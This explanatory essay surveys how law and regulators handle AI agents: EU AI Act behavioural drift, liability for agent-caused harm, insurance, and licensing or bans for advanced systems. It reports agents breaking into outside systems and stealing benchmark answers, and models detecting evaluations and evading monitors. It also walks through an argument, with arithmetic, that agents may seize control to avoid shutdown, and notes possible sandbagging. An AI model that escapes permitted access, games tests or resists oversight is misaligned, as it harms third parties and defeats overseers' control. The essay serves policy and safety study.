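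Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs on X-rays from one brand of scanner. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a second brand, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of cases in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old version. The manufacturer could not release a version under the plan if it found only 93%. The FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device generally has to keep its intended use.

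A similar plan could let a water agent retrain its demand forecast every month, subject to a maximum forecasting error. But the plan cannot cover "find cheaper ways to run the pumps", because nobody can choose the right safety test before knowing the method. A test designed for night pumping would check that the reservoirs never ran dry, but could easily miss low pressure on a hill.

The provider could instead plan around limits, and let the agent use any method that a separate model of the network predicted would keep every street above 1.5 bar. Someone would still have to choose the right quantities to limit, as with order limits in trading. An agent limited only on pressure might save money by leaving water in the reservoirs until its chlorine had broken down.

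Another gap in Article 43(4) concerns the many agents that run on a fixed language model and change only by keeping notes on what has worked before. It is uncertain whether such a system "continues to learn" in the legal sense.

### Behaviour that drifts

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this kind of gradual change through use "runtime behavioural drift" in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. A provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed cannot show that the agent still matches the version it assessed, or that it planned for the changes.

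The conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable". An agent that logs each action and works within fixed limits might comply. But a log of pump settings records only what the agent did, and someone still has to decide how much change is too much. European trading firms face the same difficulty when small recalibrations of an algorithm add up.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is good advice for optimising systems because the inventory is much shorter than the list of possible methods. The water agent can choose among millions of pumping schedules, but it can take only a few kinds of action, including changing the pressure. An engineer who saw pressure changes in the inventory would probably have asked about the hill, without having to guess the agent's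 method. Nannini and colleagues also recommend restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model, where the model cannot override them. One reason for caution is that training by reward may teach an agent to evade oversight.

When they wrote in April 2026, the Commission had published no guidance specifically on agents, and most of the technical standards were still confidential drafts. They cite a report in which The Future Society, a nonprofit, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The guidelines of May 2026 cover how to classify linked agents, but not drift.

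### Rules that officials can revise

The main argument for the Act is that its duties are broad enough to cover methods nobody has thought of. Article 9 requires the provider to keep looking for risks, including in data from actual use, and does not limit the search to a list of dangerous behaviours. The low-pressure method therefore becomes the provider's responsibility as soon as monitoring reveals it. National authorities can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with every requirement but is still dangerous. California's regulator had a similar power when it took Waymo off the freeways.

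The details are in documents that officials can change without rewriting the Act. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply, and standards bodies can update those standards. Developers and officials can revise the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. The July amendments created categories of expertise for outside assessors, including "search and optimisation" and "Agentic AI", although assessors have no role in most Annex III uses.

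The drawback of this flexibility is that companies can't learn much from a broad duty such as "appropriate" robustness until the standards exist. The standards were late, which was one reason the EU delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months. A standard for agents could also be out of date by the time the drafters agree on it. Nannini and colleagues found that major new research on attacks against agents had appeared too late for the draft cybersecurity standard.

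The rules for general-purpose models took effect sooner than those for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. A company that connects one of their models to a city's pumps will have no duties under the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

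## AI agents: who answers when the system chooses the means

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of several other organisations. An agent cannot pay damages or stand trial, so the law has to find a person or company to answer for what it did. That is difficult when nobody chose the agent's methods or knew about them.

### The incidents of 2026

During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reportedly took the answers to a benchmark of hacking tasks. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other public services. Also in July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported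 that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find answers to a benchmark that was impossible to solve.

Both cases resemble the cheating that CheatBench measured, except that these agents targeted systems outside their assignment, and in OpenAI's case those systems belonged to someone else.

A month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).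 The count includes only cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so the real number could be higher.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), responded on 8 October. It asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute how agents are tested and used, according to 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also asked businesses to submit evidence by 20 November on how they manage agents. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, warns that when an agent handles personal data, British law mostly holds the business that uses it responsible, even though another company built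 it.

### What the rules assume

A regulator can reasonably hold a company responsible for risks that the company can foresee and control. Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents undermine the assumption that companies can do both. In their terms, the user has "goal autonomy" because they decide what the agent should achieve, while the agent has "solution autonomy" because it decides how to achieve it.

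Knowledge and control are also spread across several companies. The developer builds the model, the deployer adapts it into a product, and the user puts the product to work.

| Company | What it knows | What it may not know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's limits and known faults | How customers will use the model | Training and built-in safeguards |
| Deployer | The industry it sells to | Faults the developer has found, and each user's plans | The agent's tools and default permissions |
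| User | The task and who could be affected | Faults and assumptions from earlier stages | The goal, the permissions, and whether to use an agent at all |

The user could require its suppliers to disclose what they know, but suppliers keep much of it confidential, and a user may not know what to ask for. Some faults appear only when several companies' software runs together, so suppliers may have nothing to disclose beforehand.

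Companies already answer for employees who do unexpected things, but Reed and colleagues think AI agents are harder to predict than employees. An agent may confuse correlation with causation, or take risks that its user would refuse. If someone asks it to explain a decision, it can give a plausible account that may not reflect the real cause.

The rules can discourage a firm from watching its agent closely, because detailed records may prove that it knew about a problem, whereas a firm with few records can claim ignorance. The same record can also count against the firm under several laws. For example, a bank whose monitoring finds bias in its lending agent may have evidence that it breached financial, data-protection and equality law.

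### Platforms, data protection and finance

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take care to reduce the risk from illegal content and content that is harmful to children. It covers content that users generate, upload or share on a service. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated the social network X, it could ask whether X had dealt with the risk of people encountering illegal AI-generated images there, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created such images.

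Reed and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a company tells an agent to promote its business. The agent decides what to post and prompts the platform's own AI to write it. It is unclear whether a "user" generated that content. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar problem, because its rules on removing illegal content assume that one user supplied the content and another asked to see it.

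Data-protection law depends less on who did what. The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must achieve certain outcomes, such as fair processing, and be able to prove it. Choosing to use an agent is a decision about how to process the data, so the organisation answers for what the agent does. After its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected the argument. The ICO is therefore restating an existing position in its statement about autonomy.

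The duty is less strict in practice than it sounds. Regulators tend to be lenient towards organisations that follow their guidance, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for one failure in a well-run system. Reed and colleagues think this reduces the standard to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty. Little guidance exists yet for agents, since the ICO's main guidance on AI predates generative models.

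British financial regulation also sets outcomes, and it makes named senior managers personally responsible for their part of the business. The Mills Review (2026), which examined AI's long-term effects on retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), doubts that this will be enough. In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, it warns that the regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" and that managers may lack meaningful control. The review leaves liability to later reform.

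It does recommend that the FCA use its own AI agents to supervise firms. Many firms rely on the same models, cloud services and data, so a fault in one of these could harm customers across the industry before any single firm saw a pattern. Firms that use similar models may also make similar decisions without communicating, as the simulated traders did. A parliamentary committee has recommended stress tests for this kind of risk by the end of 2026.

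### Bringing in the suppliers

Reed and colleagues want regulators to reach developers and deployers as well as users, and one way to do this is through contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. AI companies may be less willing to make promises about an agent whose actions they cannot predict.

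Governments can also regulate the supplier directly. Since 2025, the British government has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company must then assess itself every year and rehearse its response to incidents. The scheme mainly addresses disruption, so it would apply more clearly to a model that went offline than to one that kept running but recommended unsuitable pensions.

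Many of the suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. A supplier could also face contradictory demands from different countries, particularly over online speech, where national laws vary more than in finance.

Regulators would also need a standard for judging an agent's decisions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, which is close to the test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. The standard is workable because other professionals can say what a competent person would have done. But it does not account for the scale of a failure. A faulty model might make the same mistake in thousands of cases in one afternoon, while a careless human adviser's mistake would not spread to other advisers.

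Finally, they want supervisors to see logs while agents are running, and perhaps to be able to suspend the agents, because reviewing a firm's paperwork months later would be too slow. Microsoft funded the research, although several of these proposals would increase its own obligations.

### One accident, four legal claims

Regulators can punish a firm, but a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, though experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would change this.

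Suppose an advertising agency tells its AI sales agent to win a supermarket's account. A software company built the agent on a model from a large AI developer. To improve its pitch, the agent collects data from a haulier that delivers to the supermarket, and its requests crash the haulier's booking system for two days. The haulier loses $300,000, mostly in missed orders. Nobody at the agency knew the haulier existed, and the haulier has no contract with any of the three companies.

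To win a claim in **negligence**, the haulier must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

Suppose each customer's sales agent has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident like this. The agency could pay staff $5,000 a year to approve every outside system the agent contacts, but this would prevent an expected loss of only $3,000 a year, so the agency was not careless to go without these checks. The software company could spend $50,000 a year to limit the agent's requests for all 1,000 of its customers, which would prevent expected losses of $3 million a year. The claim against the software company is therefore much stronger, although the 1% figure may be hard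 to prove in court. The agency would be in a worse position if it had ignored a warning that the agent sometimes overloaded other companies' systems.

The developer is harder to hold liable. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that a developer is negligent only if it failed to take a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have worked. If no developer knows how to train a model that reliably avoids such accidents, the haulier cannot point to a precaution that this developer failed to take.

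Even if the developer skipped useful training, the accident might have happened anyway. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice. If the extra training would have had a 40% chance of preventing the crash, the developer would pay 40% of the $300,000 loss, or $120,000. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, but later withdrew it, as CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* describes.

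According to the law firm Jones Walker, California's AB 316, signed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly at fault. Under this law, the agency could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the agent to contact a haulier.

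Courts in England and many American states also generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The haulier's missed orders may be such a loss.

**Product liability.** A manufacturer is strictly liable, without any proof of carelessness, if a particular item leaves the factory with a flaw. Herbosch points out that an AI system's mistakes usually come from its training, so courts tend to treat them as design defects. The haulier would then have to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which is much like proving negligence. It could also claim that the software company failed to warn users, though a warning to the agency might not have protected the haulier.

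Product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so the missed orders would be hard to claim for here too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets people claim for destroyed data. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use for work, so the haulier would get nothing.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists a company's internal use of its own model among the situations that product liability covers poorly. The Hugging Face breach is probably an example, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and OpenAI had not supplied a faulty product to Hugging Face or anyone else.

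**Abnormally dangerous activities.** Anyone who uses explosives must pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. American law applies this rule to uncommon activities that can cause great harm even when people take care. Using a sales agent is common and rarely very dangerous, so the haulier would almost certainly lose this claim against the agency. Porcaro would apply the rule to advanced AI, because some of the risk to digital infrastructure cannot be removed. The rule suits a developer that runs hacking tests on its most capable models better than it suits the agency, because few companies run such tests and a model that escaped could affect almost anyone.

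An employer is usually liable for harm that an employee negligently causes while doing the job, even if the employer forbade the act. If a human salesperson had crashed the booking system while preparing the pitch, the agency would probably have to pay. But *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong that an employer would be liable for.

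Courts will probably ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct, according to lawyers whose analysis PYMNTS summarises. An instruction to win the account clearly authorises an email to the supermarket. It is debatable whether it also authorises collecting data from a haulier, and a vaguer goal leaves more room for argument. If a court instead applied the rule for employees, it would have to decide whether the software had been careless, and whether to compare it with a careful person or a careful program.

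The law is clearer about the promises an agent makes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the sales agent had offered the supermarket a discount, the agency would probably have to honour it. A United Nations model law makes an exception if the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

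The haulier's best claim is therefore in negligence against the software company. If that company is a start-up with little money, or the court rejects the claim because the loss is purely financial, the haulier will bear the cost of a sales campaign it had no part in.

### Making developers pay

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. In the haulier's case, the developer is the hardest of the three companies to sue, yet only the developer can change the model that thousands of agents run on.

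In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil had already argued for wider liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), which mainly proposed strict liability, extra damages after near misses, and compulsory insurance.

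Under strict liability, the haulier would not need to prove that anyone was careless. Weil thinks courts would find this easier to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It would also give developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas under negligence they need only adopt the established ones.

Ordinary damages cannot deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt them or stop the courts from functioning. Weil would charge developers for that risk after a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's 2024 example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims,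 so each receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

The calculation depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the jury chose 0.02%, the extra damages would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less evidence, because they act before anything has gone wrong.

The sums may also be too low, because the developer pays them only if a smaller accident happens first. If the chance of such an accident were 10%, the developer's expected payment for a $2 billion risk would be $200 million, unless the court multiplied the award by 10. American courts would resist even the award before multiplication, which is 200 times the victims' ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times that compensation will be constitutional, and existing doctrine also requires malice or recklessness.

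The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind, since the data taken were fairly harmless and more valuable data might have been within reach. But victims have little reason to sue over small losses. Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if small accidents rarely come before large ones. It also doesn't cover harms that courts do not compensate, such as when one company's release makes its rivals less cautious.

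### How far existing law can stretch

Herbosch thinks today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products that negligence and product liability law can cover them with some adjustments. Developers are usually in the best position to prevent accidents and can spread the cost through their prices. Users should be responsible when they understand the risk, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate.

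Herbosch's position is closer to Weil's than it first appears, because Herbosch accepts that current law gives developers too little incentive to make AI safe. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. That would not necessarily help the haulier, since the sales agent's training data may have been excellent and the agent may have been good at winning accounts. It caused the crash by pursuing its objective in a way that nobody had ruled out.

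The two differ more over innovation. Herbosch argues that early AI products benefit future users, who cannot yet pay for them, so heavy liability could delay useful tools. Weil answers that governments should subsidise those benefits directly, because making victims bear the losses is a poorly targeted way to subsidise companies. Weil's argument is more convincing for someone like the haulier, who neither chose the agent nor gained from it, while Herbosch's is stronger for a user who bought a tool knowing its faults.

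### Limits built into software

The law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl expect less trouble from agents. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that the way programs interact can constrain agents, perhaps better than rules designed for people can. The Regulatory Review summarises this view in *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

An agent usually acts on another company's system through an interface that accepts only certain requests. A payment service can refuse any transfer above $500, whereas an employee told to spend no more than $500 may still sign a contract for $5,000. A bank can require a person's confirmation, and the haulier could have slowed or blocked a program that sent too many requests. These are operating limits, like the order limits in trading. Unlike training an agent to obey the law, they do not depend on how the agent reasons.

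Desai and Riedl are probably right about most commercial transactions, where both sides want the software to work and can agree on the permitted actions. Their argument is weaker when an agent can get round the interface. OpenAI's models, for example, entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Many agents also use websites designed for people, which may have no suitable limit to enforce.

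Someone also has to pay for the limits, and if the haulier must protect itself from every badly behaved agent, the victims pay. Liability can shift that cost back to the companies that release agents, so limits and liability work better together. Desai and Riedl themselves reject legal personhood for AI and hold people responsible for what their agents do.

### Insurance and bonds

Liability is little use against a company that cannot pay damages. Weil would require AI companies to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover, or find investors willing to stand behind it. The insurer's decision would act as a private form of prior approval, and the developer would face a cost as soon as it created the risk, not years later after a judgment. *Insuring emerging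 risks* (2025) also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, strict liability for some harms, and larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Insurers need to estimate how often accidents will happen and who will be liable. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI makes both foreseeability and causation uncertain. Car insurers have decades of crash records, but there may be no records for a new AI model, and an agent can find new methods after the insurer has set the premium.

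Accidents that happen together are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $300,000 loss. The average cost is $30 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer will usually receive between 80 and 120 claims a year, and can safely charge each business a little more than $3,000. But if all the businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $3 billion in a year with a faulty update. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could hold that much in reserve for a single product.

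Governments sometimes limit an industry's liability and cover the largest losses themselves, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957. Weil opposes this for AI because developers would then have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The objection is sound if liability is mainly meant to deter accidents, but victims of a very large accident might still need the government to compensate them.

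Neither liability nor insurance works if nobody can find the agent's owner. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Eric Alston for automatic penalties backed by bonds that owners would post in advance. The proposal is meant for owners who are anonymous, penniless or abroad, and for harms that arise when many individually harmless agents interact. An online marketplace could, for example, require a $10,000 bond for each agent and deduct from it whenever the agent broke a rule.

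Such a penalty would arrive much faster than a court's, and an owner could include it in the agent's objective from the start. But a computer would have to recognise the violation, so the rule would depend on a proxy that an agent might learn to game. The size of the bond would also be hard to set, because $10,000 would cover only about 3% of the haulier's loss, while $300,000 would keep most small businesses from using agents.

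## Prior approval or prohibition for the most capable systems

Damages and bonds can compensate a haulier for two lost days of business, but they would be little use if an AI system escaped human control altogether, because nobody would be able to collect the money. Some researchers therefore want governments to stop developers from building systems that could escape control. The main bills in the US Congress would instead make developers submit their most advanced models for evaluation. The choice between these approaches depends largely on how much an evaluation can reveal about a system that may detect that it is being tested.

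### The argument for a ban

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in the journal *Science*. It concerns long-term planning agents, AI systems that plan over long horizons towards a goal more effectively than people do. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train an agent to maximise a reward, and people can withhold that reward or switch the agent off.
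2. The agent can therefore expect more reward in the long run if it takes this power away from people.
3. If the agent is capable enough, it will succeed when it gets the opportunity.
4. A safety test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until the test is over.
5. Since nobody can show that such an agent is safe, governments should not let developers build one.

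*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a fellow, adds that the resources needed to build these agents "should be subject to stringent controls". In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, Cohen said that governments should relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe, but as of September 2024 he did not think anyone had even a roadmap for this.

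### Why an agent might seek control

Suppose an agent receives one point of reward a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that people switch it off for good. It can expect about 1,000 points in total. If it took control of its own reward and power supply, it might reduce the daily risk to 0.01% and expect 10,000 points. If it tried and failed, people would switch it off immediately and it would get nothing. An agent that cares only about total reward should try if its chance of success is above 10%.

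An agent that counts only the next 10 days of reward can expect 9.96 points if it leaves people in charge and just under 10 if it takes over. It would gain from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.6%. Most of the incentive to take over in this example therefore comes from the long horizon. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and values only the reward it receives before the door opens. By the time its actions affect the outside world, it has nothing more to gain from them. Such an agent could answer hard questions, but it would be too slow and isolated for most commercial work.

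The calculation assumes that the agent pursues reward, which is less certain for a trained neural network than for an ideal maximiser. Training can produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded, as in the red doors example. Cohen's argument also assumes that the agent considers that tampering with its reward might bring it more, and that it can explore this without losing much reward. Cohen expects the most capable learners to meet these two conditions because open-minded exploration helps them get more reward.

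A different goal would not necessarily remove the danger. An agent that wants to run a profitable company for 20 years also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't run the company afterwards, while an agent that wants only to finish today's report has much less reason. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says that nobody knows how to make them reliably. The claim that agents with long-term goals have an incentive to seek control is thus well supported, but it is still unclear how often training produces such goals.

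### Whether today's agents fit

In 2024 Cohen considered language models a hybrid of reinforcement learning and imitation. They were technically reinforcement learners, because developers had trained them on human ratings, but their strength came mostly from imitating human text. A model may need extraordinary computing ability to predict how a person would continue an essay, but the essay it produces is only about as good as the person's. Cohen would therefore exempt systems that purely imitate people.

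Today's agents are further from pure imitation, because developers now use reinforcement learning to teach them long tasks. This training also seems to make them game their objectives more often. They work for longer without help than earlier models did, but even a task that takes several days is short compared with the time horizons in the argument, and there is much less evidence about planning over months or years.

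The legal definition that Cohen and colleagues propose would cause disputes. It covers an algorithm "designed to produce plans" and to prefer the plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long horizon. A developer could say that it had designed a general assistant, even if a customer then told it to run a business for a year. The EU has the same difficulty with the "intended purpose" of a general office agent. Present agents therefore partly fit the definition, and a customer's use could make some fit it fully.

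### What a passed test shows

There is good evidence that language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

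*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness caused the difference. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

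Despite these results, testing is still useful for now. Suppose a dangerous agent misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in none that it believes are tests. If it recognises half of the tests, a series of 300 is almost certain to expose it. If it recognises 99%, the chance of exposing it falls to 26%. In that case, an examiner who started with a 10% estimate that the agent was dangerous should only lower it to 7.6% after the agent passes all 300 tests. Passing is weaker evidence of safety the more tests an agent can recognise, though failing even one remains strong evidence of danger.

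Some evidence also supports the other half of the dilemma, that a realistic test may be unsafe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

The argument treats tests of behaviour as the only evidence available, but researchers can also study a model's internal workings, although their tools are still incomplete. They can also test whether an agent is able to escape, since an agent without that ability poses little danger whatever its goals. However, an agent could deliberately underperform on such a test, so the problem remains. Cohen replies that schemes to trick an agent might succeed for years, and fill hundreds of papers, until an agent sees through them. That is possible, but it does not establish the level of capability at which the schemes will fail, and a regulator has to set a threshold.

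### OpenAI's own gate

A company can refuse to release its own model. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

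Tests detected misbehaviour in a leading model, and the company gave up a release in a very competitive market. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that testing is uninformative. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and reported that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. This result is harder to interpret, because the model may behave better, be better at recognising simulations, or both. If a company rejects each version until one passes, it selects for whatever makes a model pass. This is Goodhart's law again, with the safety test as the proxy. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so a company with weaker standards could have released the same model.

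### What drug and aircraft regulators know

Advocates of licensing often point out that governments already require approval for drugs and aircraft. Those approval processes work fairly well because the regulators know things that an AI regulator does not.

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company usually tests it on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then up to several thousand. The larger trials randomly assign patients to either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The results apply to other patients because their bodies work in much the same way, and because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and act differently. Rarer side effects can still appear after approval, so the regulator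 keeps collecting reports.

Aircraft regulators face risks too small to measure directly. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. Engineers therefore estimate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers also know the physics well enough to test a wing by bending it past the greatest load it should ever meet.

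That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. An agent trying to get past two safeguards would look for a way past both, so a regulator could not multiply their failure rates. There is also no known equivalent of the greatest load on a wing for an agent that may meet any situation and invent its own methods.

Even an ordinary product can be designed to detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engine software detected the conditions of American emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads. AI regulators could similarly compare a model's test results with records of its real use, which would help them detect deception or minor rule-breaking. But this would be a poor way to discover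 that a model would attempt a takeover, because by the time the attempt appeared in the records, it might be too late to stop it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes another advantage that nuclear regulators have. They sort facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. For AI, there is no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous, and there are no agreed safeguards for each level of risk. The framework would have federal agencies publish an AI hazard scale within six months. They could probably meet that deadline, but the scale would be only as good as the tests used to place models on it.

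### Three American bills

The United States already has an informal version of prior approval. In an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI itself once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

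*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would put federal AI oversight into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
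| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or external use |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug licensing, because a developer could not release an advanced model until it had approval. The SAFE AI Act would require testing earlier, before the developer uses a model internally. That matters for the argument about escape, since an agent inside a laboratory may already have access to valuable computers. The Hugging Face breach came from a model that was still being tested, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

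The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would help a victim like the haulier. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says companies would face civil penalties for violations. It describes the power to stop a model as an emergency measure for serious and immediate danger.

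The SAFE draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. These powers do not depend on a model passing a test. Hashim and colleagues think they would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They are the closest any of the bills comes to what Cohen and colleagues want, although CAISI could choose not to use them.

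Timing is the draft's main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months of 2026, so the first full evaluations might involve models several generations newer than those the legislators had in mind. The SAFE draft is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, and it would need many more supporters to pass.

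The FRONTIER Act's timetable depends on how quickly officials write its rules. The July version gives them 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The MONITOR Act could build on the approvals the administration already gives informally, but the verifiers would still need time to prepare.

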